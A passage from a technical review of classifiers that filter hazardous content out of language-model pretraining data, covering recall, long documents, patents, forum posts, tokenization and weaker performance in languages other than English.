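This is better evidence of recall on the web than the keyword list's test scores. Nearly all the pretraining text came from web pages, so if the filter had missed most of the relevant ones, the model would probably have learned more from them. It is also the best available evidence about the classifier. In one run, the classifier reviewed every document the list had flagged, and those it judged harmless were put back into the training data. The resulting model scored 35.3% and 25.7% in the two formats, almost the same as when the researchers deleted every flagged document, so the classifier seems to have put back little text that taught the model proxy knowledge.

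Even so, the evidence is partly circular. The benchmark's questions come from the same collection of proxy papers that supplied the list's terms and the classifier's gold labels. Low scores show that the model learned little about the topics in those papers, but they leave open how the filter would handle hazards that the papers didn't cover or that web authors discuss in different words.

### Training on papers and web pages together

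Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford had a test set of only web text in their related work on removing medical tokens. They drew their training text from 128,000 documents. Roughly a quarter were web pages from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus they planned to filter. The rest came in equal parts from seven academic and literary sources, including PubMed, several preprint servers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. They trained the classifiers on 8.2 million tokens from this mix, half of them medical.

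The teacher was Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model whose internal activity was split by a sparse autoencoder into many separate features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. The researchers found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token medical if at least two of them responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to cover whole phrases like "insert the catheter". The scores below therefore measure agreement with these automatic labels, which the researchers describe as noisy.

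Each classifier has two scores, one on a validation set with the same mix of sources as the training data and one on a test set containing only web pages.

| Classifier | F1 on the mix | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| Small RoBERTa-style model | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two-direction model, 61M | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with PubMed added to pretraining | 0.834 | 0.877 |
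| Two-direction model, 113M | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Two-direction model, 224M (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The two-direction models have one network that reads the text forwards and another that reads it backwards. The classifier uses both outputs, so its prediction can depend on the words on either side of a token. This context matters for a word like "virus", which may refer to a disease or a computer program.

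Every classifier did better on web pages than on the mix, even though most of the training documents were not web pages. A separate classifier that judges whole documents, trained on labels from Claude Sonnet 4, showed the same pattern, scoring an F1 of 0.922 on the mix and 0.941 on web pages. This is encouraging for anyone with mostly papers to train on, but the experiment doesn't test a move from papers to unfamiliar web text. All the classifiers had seen web pages in training, and all the custom-built ones had also been pretrained on FineWeb-Edu. Measuring how much the web pages mattered would have required training a version without them and running it on the same web test.

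The web pages may also be easier to classify. The academic sources included biology and chemistry preprints, which can be hard to tell from medicine, while a typical web page is probably more clearly about health or not. If three-quarters of the validation set is academic text, and if F1 averages in proportion (it does so only roughly), the final classifier would score about 0.84 on the academic part, compared with 0.89 on web pages. A hazard filter could have the same weakness, because the papers closest to a dangerous subject are often harmless ones from the same field.

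The two columns are also hard to compare because F1, like precision, depends on how common the target is. A classifier that catches 90% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 10% of the others has an F1 of 0.90 when half the tokens are medical, but only 0.78 when a fifth are. This difference is larger than any gap between the columns. If medical tokens were rarer in the web set than in the mix, the web scores would understate how well the classifiers did there. Comparisons within a column are safer, because every classifier in it was tested on the same tokens.

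One of those comparisons matters for choosing a base model. Rathi and Radford replaced half of the base model's pretraining text with PubMed papers. F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the mixed validation set but fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages. They call the change an improvement because of the first result. Both differences could be chance, since F1 could easily vary by a few thousandths between training runs. But the two test sets favor opposite choices, and the web test is the better guide for a corpus that consists mostly of web pages.

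Other choices made more difference. Replacing ModernBERT-large with the two-direction model raised F1 by 0.036 on the mix and 0.068 on web pages, although the two-direction model has less than a third as many parameters. The researchers suspect that pretraining on FineWeb-Edu helped by exposing the base model to the kind of educational text it would have to classify. Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since the models also differ in design.

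Pretraining on scientific text did not make up for an older design. Both teams tried SciBERT, which was pretrained on scientific papers, and found it worse than ModernBERT. Rathi and Radford found the same for BioLinkBERT, a biomedical model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier by adjusting all of ModernBERT's parameters, while Rathi and Radford left the base model unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, partly because they expected this to rely less on accidental cues. That is a sensible precaution when most of the hazardous examples share one genre, but neither team compared the two methods on new kinds of text.

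These differences in F1 seem to matter for the finished model. Rathi and Radford filtered a pretraining corpus with each classifier, setting thresholds so that each removed 20% of the tokens, and trained language models on the results. The classifiers with higher F1 were better at removing medical knowledge while leaving other knowledge intact.

Builders may also need to move the other way, from web pages to more formal documents. Hugging Face already had a classifier for educational web pages from building FineWeb-Edu, but it developed a new one to select educational text from PDFs. *FinePDFs-Edu* reports that the team followed a similar recipe, using new examples labelled by a large model, Qwen3-235B. Selecting educational text is another related task, and the decision doesn't show how badly the old classifier would have done on PDFs, only that the team thought new labels were worth the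 effort.

### Long documents

Full papers are usually much longer than web pages, and a small classifier can read only a limited number of tokens at once. ModernBERT's limit is 8,192 tokens, while Rathi and Radford used 1,024 for their own classifiers. In O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus, the average document has about 1,220 tokens:

(500 × 10⁹ tokens) / (410 × 10⁶ documents) ≈ 1,220.

With that average, at most about 15% of the documents can exceed ModernBERT's limit. A full paper of 10,000 tokens exceeds it, and is about ten times as long as a 1,024-token limit allows.

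O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and scored every chunk, rather than only the beginning of the document. They flagged a document if any chunk passed the threshold, which is the same as using the highest chunk score as the document's score.

Using the average score would work badly for a hazard confined to one passage. Suppose a paper has 20 chunks, one of which contains a dangerous protocol and scores 0.95, while the other 19 score 0.01. The average is

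(0.95 + 19 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.057,

which is below most thresholds. The highest score is 0.95, so the filter would remove the paper.

The drawback of using the highest score is that every extra chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless chunk has probability p of passing the threshold, and the chunks are independent, then a harmless document with n chunks is flagged with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

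A classifier with a false alarm rate of 1% per chunk would delete about 18% of harmless documents that are 20 chunks long (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

The next table applies the formula to a typical web page and a full paper, again with a false alarm rate of 1% per chunk.

| Reading limit | Web page of 1,220 tokens | Paper of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 1 chunk, 1.0% | 2 chunks, 2.0% |
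| 1,024 tokens | 2 chunks, 2.0% | 10 chunks, 9.6% |
| 512 tokens | 3 chunks, 3.0% | 20 chunks, 18.2% |

The chunks of a document share a subject and an author, so a classifier that wrongly flags one is more likely to wrongly flag the others. If all 20 chunks always received the same decision, the document's false alarm rate would stay at 1%. The true rate probably lies between 1% and the 18% expected if the chunks were independent, and a builder can measure it by running the classifier on harmless papers. Keeping the document's rate at 1% with 20 independent chunks would require a false alarm rate of 0.05% per chunk. That would take a higher threshold, which would miss more hazardous chunks.

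Length also raises recall. Suppose the classifier catches 70% of hazardous chunks. Recall on web pages with a single chunk is then 0.70. If a paper spreads the hazardous material over three chunks and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97. A filter could therefore have higher recall and more false alarms on papers than on web pages even if it classified individual passages equally well in both. To separate the effect of length from the effect of genre, a builder can compare papers and web pages with the same number of chunks.

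A longer reading limit reduces the number of chunks and gives the classifier more context for each decision. O'Brien and colleagues think the longer limit is probably why ModernBERT did better than the older BERT and SciBERT in their early experiments. They didn't test this directly, for example by restricting ModernBERT to shorter passages, so its newer design may be part of the reason.

Chunks also create a problem in training, because a label for a whole document may be wrong for parts of it. A hazardous paper has acknowledgements and a reference list, and a student trained on those chunks as hazardous examples may learn to flag reference lists. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, the document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but the teacher labelled only half of the tokens in those documents as medical. Many other documents (about 40%) had some medical tokens, but these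 made up no more than 10% of each document.

This problem may be less serious than it looks. The same researchers trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its document. These classifiers matched the token-level labels almost as well as classifiers trained on those labels, and filtered almost as well. A builder who has expert labels for whole papers can therefore reasonably start with those, and have experts mark the dangerous passages in a smaller set of papers to check which chunks the student flags.

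## Patents, forum posts and specialist wording

A common painkiller appears as acetaminophen in research papers. In a patent, it may appear as N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide, or only as one of thousands of compounds covered by a general formula. On a forum, people will probably write Tylenol. A student classifier trained on papers has learned the first name but may not recognise the others.

Anthropic and the *Deep Ignorance* project published no separate results on patents or forum posts for the two hazard filters described earlier. The figures below come from related tasks, mainly finding chemical names, classifying patents and detecting hate speech.

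### Patents

Patents are much longer than journal articles. *Recognizing chemicals in patents* (Habibi, Wiegandt and colleagues, 2016) compared 17,000 of each and found that the patents averaged 17,736 words and the articles 3,512. Even a classifier that reads 8,192 tokens at a time would have to split the average patent into at least three chunks, each of which could cause a false alarm. Sentences were about equally long in both genres, but the patents had four times as many three-letter acronyms, which are often ambiguous.

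Patents are also worded differently from scientific papers. Applicants want to claim as much as possible and often blur their procedures slightly to make copying harder. A step that a scientist would report with one temperature and one solvent may become a range of temperatures and a list of solvents. *Chemical entity recognition in patents by combining dictionary-based and statistical approaches* describes chemical patents as a mixture of scientific, technical and legal language that can run to hundreds of pages. Some patent offices also digitise documents with optical character recognition (OCR), which introduces spelling errors, as *Improving Chemical Named Entity Recognition in Patents with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) points out.

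Habibi and colleagues took two programs that mark chemical names, both trained on abstracts of scientific papers, and ran them on patents without retraining. F1 was about 10% lower on patent abstracts than on paper abstracts, and nearly 18% lower on full patents.

Some of the larger drop comes from differences in labelling rules. The experts who labelled one set of full patents counted water as a chemical, while those who labelled the patent abstracts did not. *CEAR* (2024) describes the same problem with two collections of biomedical papers, only one of which treats DNA and RNA as chemicals. The 10% drop is better evidence of a genre effect, because one of the programs was trained on text labelled under almost the same rules as the patent abstracts.

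Retraining on patents improved the results, but they stayed below those for paper abstracts. Precision was also at least 12% lower on full patents than on patent abstracts, even when the training and test documents were of the same type.

A hazard filter judges whole documents, which contain more clues than a single name, so it might lose less accuracy. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, tested document classification, using only titles and abstracts. They compared encoders, models that turn text into a list of numbers for a classifier to use. For each task, they left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on labelled examples from the same genre as the test. The patent tasks included identifying a patent's technical field and type of owner.

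| Encoder | Main training text | Average F1, paper tasks | Average F1, patent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciNCL | Papers | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| PaECTER | Patents | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| ChronoBERT-2024 | Web pages | 64.6 | 65.7 |
| SciTBERT-2024-CI | Papers, patents and web pages | 64.0 | 68.2 |

The two columns cover different tasks, so scores are mainly comparable within a column. On patents, the best and worst of these encoders were 2.5 points apart. The gap was wider on patent tasks that required searching for related documents, where SciNCL scored 16.0 and SciTBERT-2024-CI scored 23.5.

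Every classifier in this comparison was trained on labelled patents, so the small gaps suggest that an encoder pretrained on few patents is adequate for a builder who has such labels. Habibi and colleagues' programs were trained without labelled patents and lost much more performance. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, and titles and abstracts omit the detailed description, where a dangerous method would appear.

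### Forum posts

A forum post may be a single line that makes sense only within its thread. "Use twice as much and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough, stain remover or something dangerous. If the corpus stores each post separately, the student has almost no context for classifying it. Whole threads provide that context, but one dangerous reply may be among a hundred harmless ones. Builders should therefore test the student on posts as the corpus stores them.

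Short, informal text isn't necessarily hard to classify. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) reports on six models trained and tested on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Their accuracy ranged from 89.7%, for a method based on weighted word counts, to 93.2%. On conversations from Gab and Reddit, accuracy ranged from 85.6% to 91.9%. The paper suggests that the surrounding conversation helped, but confirming this would require comparing results on the same posts with and without it.

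Classifiers tend to do worse on text from sources they weren't trained on. According to *HateBench* (2025), Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, had an F1 of 0.737 on its own test set and did markedly worse on other datasets. Detectors trained on several datasets generally did better. In Portuguese, *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that models trained on general social media did badly on hate aimed at minorities, and that a model trained on that kind of hate did badly on general social media. The paper attributes this to a difference in style, since everyday abuse tends to be explicit and impulsive while hate against groups is often implied.

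Extra training data helps most when it resembles the target data. In *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data*, Shahi and Majchrzak (2024) added posts from other platforms to the training data of a classifier for YouTube comments. Adding datasets with similar content, hate words and definitions of hate speech improved the results. The best combination, YouTube with Twitter and Gab, reached an F1 of 0.74 in English and 0.68 in German.

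Performance on hate speech is an imperfect guide to performance on hazards, because insults and slurs are common in pretraining data. A forum post about a hazardous procedure may refer to materials by nicknames that are absent from the student's training data.

### Rare terms in pieces

Encoders have a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a program called a tokenizer splits any word outside it into fragments. The standard tokenizer for BERT, a widely used encoder, splits "acetaminophen" into ace/tam/ino/ph/en. None of these fragments carries much information about painkillers, so the encoder has to learn what the sequence means from the sentences in which it appears. If a term is rare in the pretraining text, the encoder has few examples to learn from. Each fragment also counts toward the reading limit, so a patent that lists hundreds of compounds needs more chunks than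 its word count suggests. Words in other languages can fragment in the same way.

In *ChEmbed*, Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this for a related task, searching chemistry papers. They added 900 chemical fragments to an encoder's vocabulary, so that "acetaminophen" was split into acet/amino/phen. They scored each model by how near the top of its results it placed the right passage, with 1 as a perfect score. Training on chemistry text with the old vocabulary raised the score from 0.781 to 0.879. The new vocabulary added only another 0.003.

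The vocabulary seemed to matter more when the model had to find compounds by their function. Average precision, which is higher when the right compounds rank near the top, was 0.203 with the old vocabulary and 0.315 with the new one. The model with the new vocabulary also had an extra training stage, which may account for part of the gain. Both versions did slightly worse than the original encoder on chemistry classification, which is closer to what a hazard filter does.

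*Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) tests this more directly. The researchers built a tokenizer that splits biomedical terms much as people would and pretrained a model with it. The model recognised biomedical terms and matched them to database entries almost exactly as well as one with an ordinary tokenizer. Both models were pretrained on plenty of biomedical text, so fragmentation probably does little harm if the terms appear often enough in an encoder's pretraining text. A builder would do better to choose an encoder pretrained on relevant text than to redesign the tokenizer.

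Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues also found that average precision fell from 0.315 to 0.091 when they deleted the exact phrase naming a compound's function from its description. The model had relied heavily on that explicit statement. This result is more worrying for a hazard filter because people writing patents or forum posts may not state a compound's function outright.

### Pages that report on harm

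The opposite problem is a harmless text full of alarming words. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a filter called HarmFormer to tell such texts from harmful ones. It covers hate and violence, misinformation and other ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm, but not weapons knowledge as such. For each subject, HarmFormer labels a page safe if it is unrelated to the harm, topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, as a news report does, and toxic if it promotes the harm or gives instructions for it.

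The teacher, GPT-4o, labelled 3 million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and two cleaned corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues selected about 258,000 of these pages, leaving out most of the safe ones, to train and test HarmFormer, a student with 149 million parameters. On its own test set, HarmFormer detected toxic pages with a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85.

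These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o's recall was 0.79. If HarmFormer flags 81% of the toxic pages that GPT-4o flags and hardly any of the others, its true recall is about 0.64.

Performance also varied by subject. F1 was 0.91 for sexual content but 0.51 for hate and violence, where recall was 0.44. Most false positives were pages that reported on harm, such as an article quoting someone's hateful remarks. GPT-4o made the same mistake, so some of HarmFormer's training labels were wrong in the same way.

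News and discussion about hate and violence far outnumber toxic pages. In FineWeb, GPT-4o labelled 3.5% of pages as topical for hate and violence and 0.3% as toxic, which is 3,500 topical and 300 toxic pages in every 100,000. A filter with a recall of 0.44 would catch 132 of those toxic pages. If it also flagged 5% of the topical ones, it would delete 175 pages of news and discussion, more than the number of toxic pages it caught.

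For a hazard filter, the equivalent pages are news stories about outbreaks, arms-control treaties, safety regulations and histories of weapons programmes. They share much of their vocabulary with hazardous documents but don't explain how to do anything dangerous. Deleting them would keep the language model from learning about public health and security policy, with little gain in safety. In a mild case of this, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted a story about oil prices and the Omicron variant.

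A third label for harmless discussion, with many examples from news and policy, would help a student learn the distinction. Mendu and colleagues' definitions would need changing first because they depend largely on intent; tutorials on ethical hacking, for instance, count as topical. A well-meaning virologist can publish a dangerous method, so the labels for a hazard filter should depend on what a reader could do with the text.

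Mendu and colleagues also ran HarmFormer on 1,680 short texts, closer in length to forum posts than to web pages, from a moderation test set published by OpenAI. Recall was 0.84, but precision was only 0.64. Text length may not explain the low precision, because OpenAI's test set also differs from HarmFormer's own in its definitions and its share of toxic texts.

### Word counts and scientific encoders

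In technical subjects, a few words can often identify a relevant document. In *Accelerating Antibiotic Discovery with Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, Delmas, Wysocka and colleagues (2025) needed to find abstracts that report natural products, which are chemicals made by organisms such as fungi. They used a large language model to label about 10,000 abstracts, then trained three student models on the labels: Naive Bayes, BioBERT and SciBERT. Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from individual words and ignores their order. BioBERT is an encoder pretrained on biomedical papers, and SciBERT is one pretrained on general scientific papers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published recall and precision.

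| Student | Recall | Precision | Missed per 1,000 relevant abstracts | False positives per 1,000 relevant abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 96.8% | 77.9% | 32 | 275 |
| BioBERT | 89.8% | 91.6% | 102 | 82 |
| SciBERT | 91.1% | 88.3% | 89 | 121 |

Naive Bayes missed less than a third as many abstracts as BioBERT but raised over three times as many false alarms. These differences may only reflect where each student's threshold was set. A fair comparison would set the thresholds so that all three students had the same recall, then compare their precision.

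Naive Bayes also lost its lead in a second filter, which selected abstracts about antibacterial agents and used PubMed's subject terms as labels. Its recall was 94.2%, against 96.8% for both encoders, and its precision was the lowest. Delmas and colleagues still chose it for both tasks because they judged keyword matching good enough for tasks this simple.

These results make word counts worth trying before an encoder in a hazard filter, at least for an early stage where high recall matters most. But all of the tests used scientific abstracts. Naive Bayes can use only the words in its training set, so its performance would probably drop more than an encoder's on patents or forum posts, which use other names for the same substances.

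### How software extracts the text

A classifier's input also depends on how software converted the original page to plain text. Common Crawl supplies text it has already extracted, which often includes menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Developers can instead run their own extraction program on the raw pages. In *TAHAKOM LLM GUIDELINES AND RECIPES*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) compared two such programs on 10,000 Arabic pages. Resiliparse kept 10.6 million words and Trafilatura kept 3.8 million. Trafilatura produced cleaner text but took over 30 times as long, and it can discard real content such as captions and code blocks.

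The team then trained three fastText classifiers to pick out good-quality Arabic text, each on different examples of good and bad pages. People labelled 50 pages of ready-made text and 50 extracted with Trafilatura. The counts of good pages below follow from the published accuracy and F1.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ready-made text | Accuracy, Trafilatura text | Good pages found, ready-made text | Good pages found, Trafilatura text |
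|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 58% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 23 |
| B | 92% | 70% | 0 of 3 | 9 of 23 |
| C | 56% | 92% | 3 of 3 | 22 of 23 |

The ranking by accuracy reverses completely. Much of the reversal comes from the small number of good pages in the ready-made sample, where classifier A scored 94% by rejecting every page. C found nearly all the good pages in both formats, but wrongly accepted 22 of the 47 bad pages in ready-made text and only 3 of the 27 in Trafilatura text. The samples were small and probably contained different pages in each format, so this is weak evidence of how much the format matters. It is still a good reason to train and test a hazard filter on text from the same extraction program as the corpus, and to test it again if the program changes.

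Scanned papers and patents also need care, because OCR errors can make a keyword list miss relevant documents. *Data Darwinism* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) built a corpus of scientific books and papers, largely from scanned PDFs, and at first removed documents for OCR errors only if more than half the characters were garbled. A document with far fewer errors could still have every term on the list misspelled.

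### Choosing an encoder, labels or separate classifiers

Switching to an encoder pretrained on the right kind of text is the easiest remedy because it requires no new labels, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Improving Chemical Named Entity Recognition in Patents with Contextualized Word Embeddings* found that word embeddings trained on chemical patents worked better on patents than those trained on biomedical text. But in *Named entity recognition in chemical patents using ensemble of contextual language models* (2020), ChemBERTa, an encoder pretrained on chemistry, performed worst of the models tested. The researchers suspect this was because the other models had larger pretraining corpora. In Gebhart and Funk's comparison, an encoder trained on web pages came within a point of SciNCL on both papers and patents. Adding PubMed to pretraining made almost no difference to Rathi and Radford's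 medical classifiers. An encoder pretrained on the right subject but the wrong genre may therefore bring little benefit.

There is better evidence for using labelled samples from each genre. They helped Habibi and colleagues on patents and Shahi and Majchrzak on YouTube comments, and a builder needs some anyway to measure recall. The main constraint is expert time, so it makes sense to start with the genres least like the existing training data. A builder can look for these before labelling anything by measuring how far patents, forums and other slices lie from the training data in an encoder's numerical representation. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a classifier that predicts whether a sentence needs a citation did worse the further the test field lay from the training field by this measure.

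With a separate classifier for each genre, each one can learn what a phrase means in its own genre, even if the phrase means something different in patents than on forums. But this divides up the scarce hazardous examples. Six hundred spread evenly over six genres leave only a hundred for each classifier. This approach also needs a reliable way to sort documents by genre. Qin and colleagues sorted their corpus with the student model from *Essential-Web*. Sorting errors reduce recall. If a patent classifier has a recall of 0.9, but one patent in ten goes to a web classifier with a recall of 0.5 on patents, overall recall on patents is 0.86.

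Gebhart and Funk's results also weaken the case for a separate model for each genre, because their encoder trained on papers, patents and web pages did as well on patents as the larger patent-specific model. A single classifier trained on labelled samples from every important genre is therefore the better starting point. A genre should get its own classifier only if that classifier catches more hazards on the genre's test set at the same precision.

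## Why English-trained classifiers miss hazards in other languages

A classifier trained on English loses more of the words it relies on when the language changes than when the genre does, because an English page shares very few words with its Polish translation, while a patent and a research paper on the same compound share most of their ordinary words. The builder may also be unable to read the foreign-language pages that the classifier keeps.

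### How a hazardous page gets through

Keyword lists miss the most hazards in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues made theirs for mainly English text. Latin species names and gene symbols look the same in many languages, so a Spanish virology paper might still match. An Arabic page matches only if its author left enough of those terms in Latin letters. Making the classifier behind the list multilingual would not help with pages that don't match, because the classifier runs only on matches.

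Translating a list of offensive words is only a partial fix. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested a lexicon of offensive words that covers more than fifty languages. It flagged none of the Hindi test sentences, hateful or harmless, because the lexicon uses Hindi's own script and the sentences were in Latin letters, which is how many people write Hindi online.

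An English encoder can process any page, but its tokenizer breaks non-English words into small fragments, sometimes single bytes. Each character of Hindi script takes three bytes, so a page of 5,000 characters could take up to 15,000 tokens, nearly twice ModernBERT's limit. Fragments do little harm if they are common in the pretraining data, but an English encoder's data contains few Hindi sentences, so the encoder has not learned what the fragments mean together. The classifier has to rely on other features of the page, such as numbers, formulas and layout.

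A classifier trained on labelled English text works better in other languages if it is built on a multilingual encoder. XLM-R, a widely used one, was trained on unlabelled text in 100 languages and tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar numerical representations, whatever their language. The classifier learns which representations indicate a hazard in English, and a Polish page about the same hazard should have a similar representation.

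XLM-R's representation of a prompt depends on the prompt's language as well as its meaning. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) ran the same set of prompts through XLM-R in 100 languages and averaged the representations for each language. The averages formed clusters of related languages, whereas they would have coincided if XLM-R represented meaning alone. Bansal and Mishra explain that English labels transfer best to languages that resemble English or have plenty of pretraining text, and less well to distant languages with little of it.

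The quality and range of the pretraining text matter too. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) reports that text in low-resource languages (those with little digital text) is often badly translated or comes from narrow sources, such as Wikipedia and religious works. An encoder trained mostly on scripture in a language has had little chance to learn that language's words for laboratory methods.

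A classifier's scores can also be higher overall in one language than in another. Sabadin and colleagues found that a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R gave harmless sentences a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of hateful sentences in French but only 25% in Portuguese, where it wrongly flagged more of the harmless ones. A threshold chosen on English documents may therefore be much too strict in one language and much too lax in another.

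### Why an English corpus hides the problem

If a corpus is nearly all English, hazards in other languages barely affect overall recall. Suppose a filter has a recall of 0.95 in English and 0.40 in other languages, and 2% of the hazardous documents are not in English. Overall recall is 0.94, so close to the English figure that it hides the low recall in other languages. That low recall becomes a problem when a developer reuses the filter on a multilingual corpus.

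Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, give a rough idea of how much the weights could change. They built a searchable index of 8.6 trillion tokens of training text for Apertus, a family of open multilingual models from Switzerland, and looked for 17 chemical terms connected with weapons. About 2.96 million English documents contained at least one, as did 0.58 million in German, 0.23 million in Italian and 0.72 million in five other European languages. The languages other than English therefore supplied 34% of the matches. If hazards were divided the same way, the filter's overall recall would be

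0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.40 ≈ 0.76.

Most matches are probably harmless, because the most common terms on the list are everyday chemicals. But rarer terms clearly linked to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English. *Apertus* (2025) describes toxicity filtering with classifiers for nine languages, but the developers left text in low-resource languages unfiltered.

### Recall by language

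Neither Anthropic nor O'Brien and colleagues published recall by language for their hazard filters. The closest evidence comes from tools that detect hate speech or screen chat messages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five of these tools in eleven languages, using about 140 hateful sentences per language that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. The table converts the tools' miss rates to recall for five of the languages. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a chat message is harmful.

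| Language | Keyword lexicon | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 57.9% | 85.0% | 91.4% | 99.3% |
| German | 16.6% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 84.1% | 94.5% |
| Polish | 15.0% | 54.3% | 57.9% | 81.4% | 97.1% |
| Arabic | 0% | 48.3% | 50.3% | 36.6% | 84.1% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 81.4% | 27.9% | 22.9% | 60.0% |

PolyGuard did almost as well in Polish as in English but missed two in five Hindi sentences. The 95% interval for its Hindi recall, based on 140 sentences, is about 0.52 to 0.68, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Using a larger model didn't close the gap between languages either, since the larger Qwen3Guard had higher recall than the smaller one in English, German and Polish but lower recall in Arabic and Hindi.

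The toxicity classifier flagged 58% of the harmless Hindi sentences, so Hindi may not be its best language, even though it appears to be. A fairer comparison uses the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For PolyGuard, this probability was 0.87 in English, 0.79 in Polish, 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi. Lowering the threshold would raise recall in any language, but in Arabic and Hindi it would flag harmless text at nearly the same rate as hateful text, so those languages need a better classifier.

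PolyGuard was trained on seventeen languages, including both of these, but its training data may contain little Hindi in Latin letters. The guard models were also classifying hate speech, although their developers built them to classify requests to a chatbot. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds online-safety systems.

Guard models also do worse in African languages, even on chat. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested them on dialogues in which a chatbot either follows or breaks a written policy, first in English and then with both the dialogue and the policy in ten African languages. It reports F1 scores, which combine recall and precision.

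| Guard model | F1 in English | F1 in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard, 8B | 36.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.9 |

PolyGuard's steady score is less impressive than it looks. About half the dialogues break the policy, so a classifier that flagged all of them would score about 67. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate to produce the African-language versions and removed the poor translations from the test set, so text that people wrote in those languages might be harder to classify.

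*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap on a small sample. One guard model agreed with human judges on all 50 Korean examples but only 35 of 50 Swahili ones. The judges read the Swahili examples in Korean translation, which may have caused some of the disagreement.

Chat models aren't always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of chat models and found 22 that were easier to misuse in English than in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English, and the gap varied with the type of harm. Both papers tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests, which depends on more than recognising them.

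Small test sets can also make a classifier's error rate appear to differ between languages when it doesn't. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%. The measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. They calculate that, at that true error rate, a builder needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to have the same chance of detecting one whose rate is 5 points higher.

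Retraining can also raise the miss rate sharply in some languages while barely changing it in English. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a related medical test, measured how often a model labelled a case as routine when the patient should have seen a doctor. After fine-tuning on several languages, this rate went from 71.8% to 71.1% in English, but from about 63% to 99.4% in French and Arabic, or roughly 173 of 174 cases. Testing in English showed that the model had stopped recognising cases that needed clarification, but not that it was missing many more serious cases in French and Arabic. A builder should therefore repeat the test in every important language after each retraining.

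### From short messages to long documents

Most of these tests use single sentences or chat messages, but a pretraining document may have thousands of words, and the extra length could help the classifier. A technical paper in Arabic may contain clues that a two-line message usually lacks, such as formulas, English abbreviations and an English reference list, any of which could raise its score.

Document length could also lower recall. When a tokenizer splits words into more pieces, a document fills more chunks, and the dangerous passage may fall in a chunk with no English in it. Guard models learn from messages that ask for something harmful, but a paper can describe a dangerous method without asking for anything. Low recall on chat in a language is therefore a reason to test a hazard filter in that language, but it doesn't predict the filter's recall on documents.

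*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) provides some evidence on long web pages from a related task, selecting good-quality text, though it evaluates the language model trained on the selected text rather than the classifier's recall. Classifiers trained on several languages gave the best results in Spanish and Chinese. But one Arabic classifier, trained on an expanded set of examples, produced a slightly worse language model than using no filter.

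### How missed text reaches users of other languages

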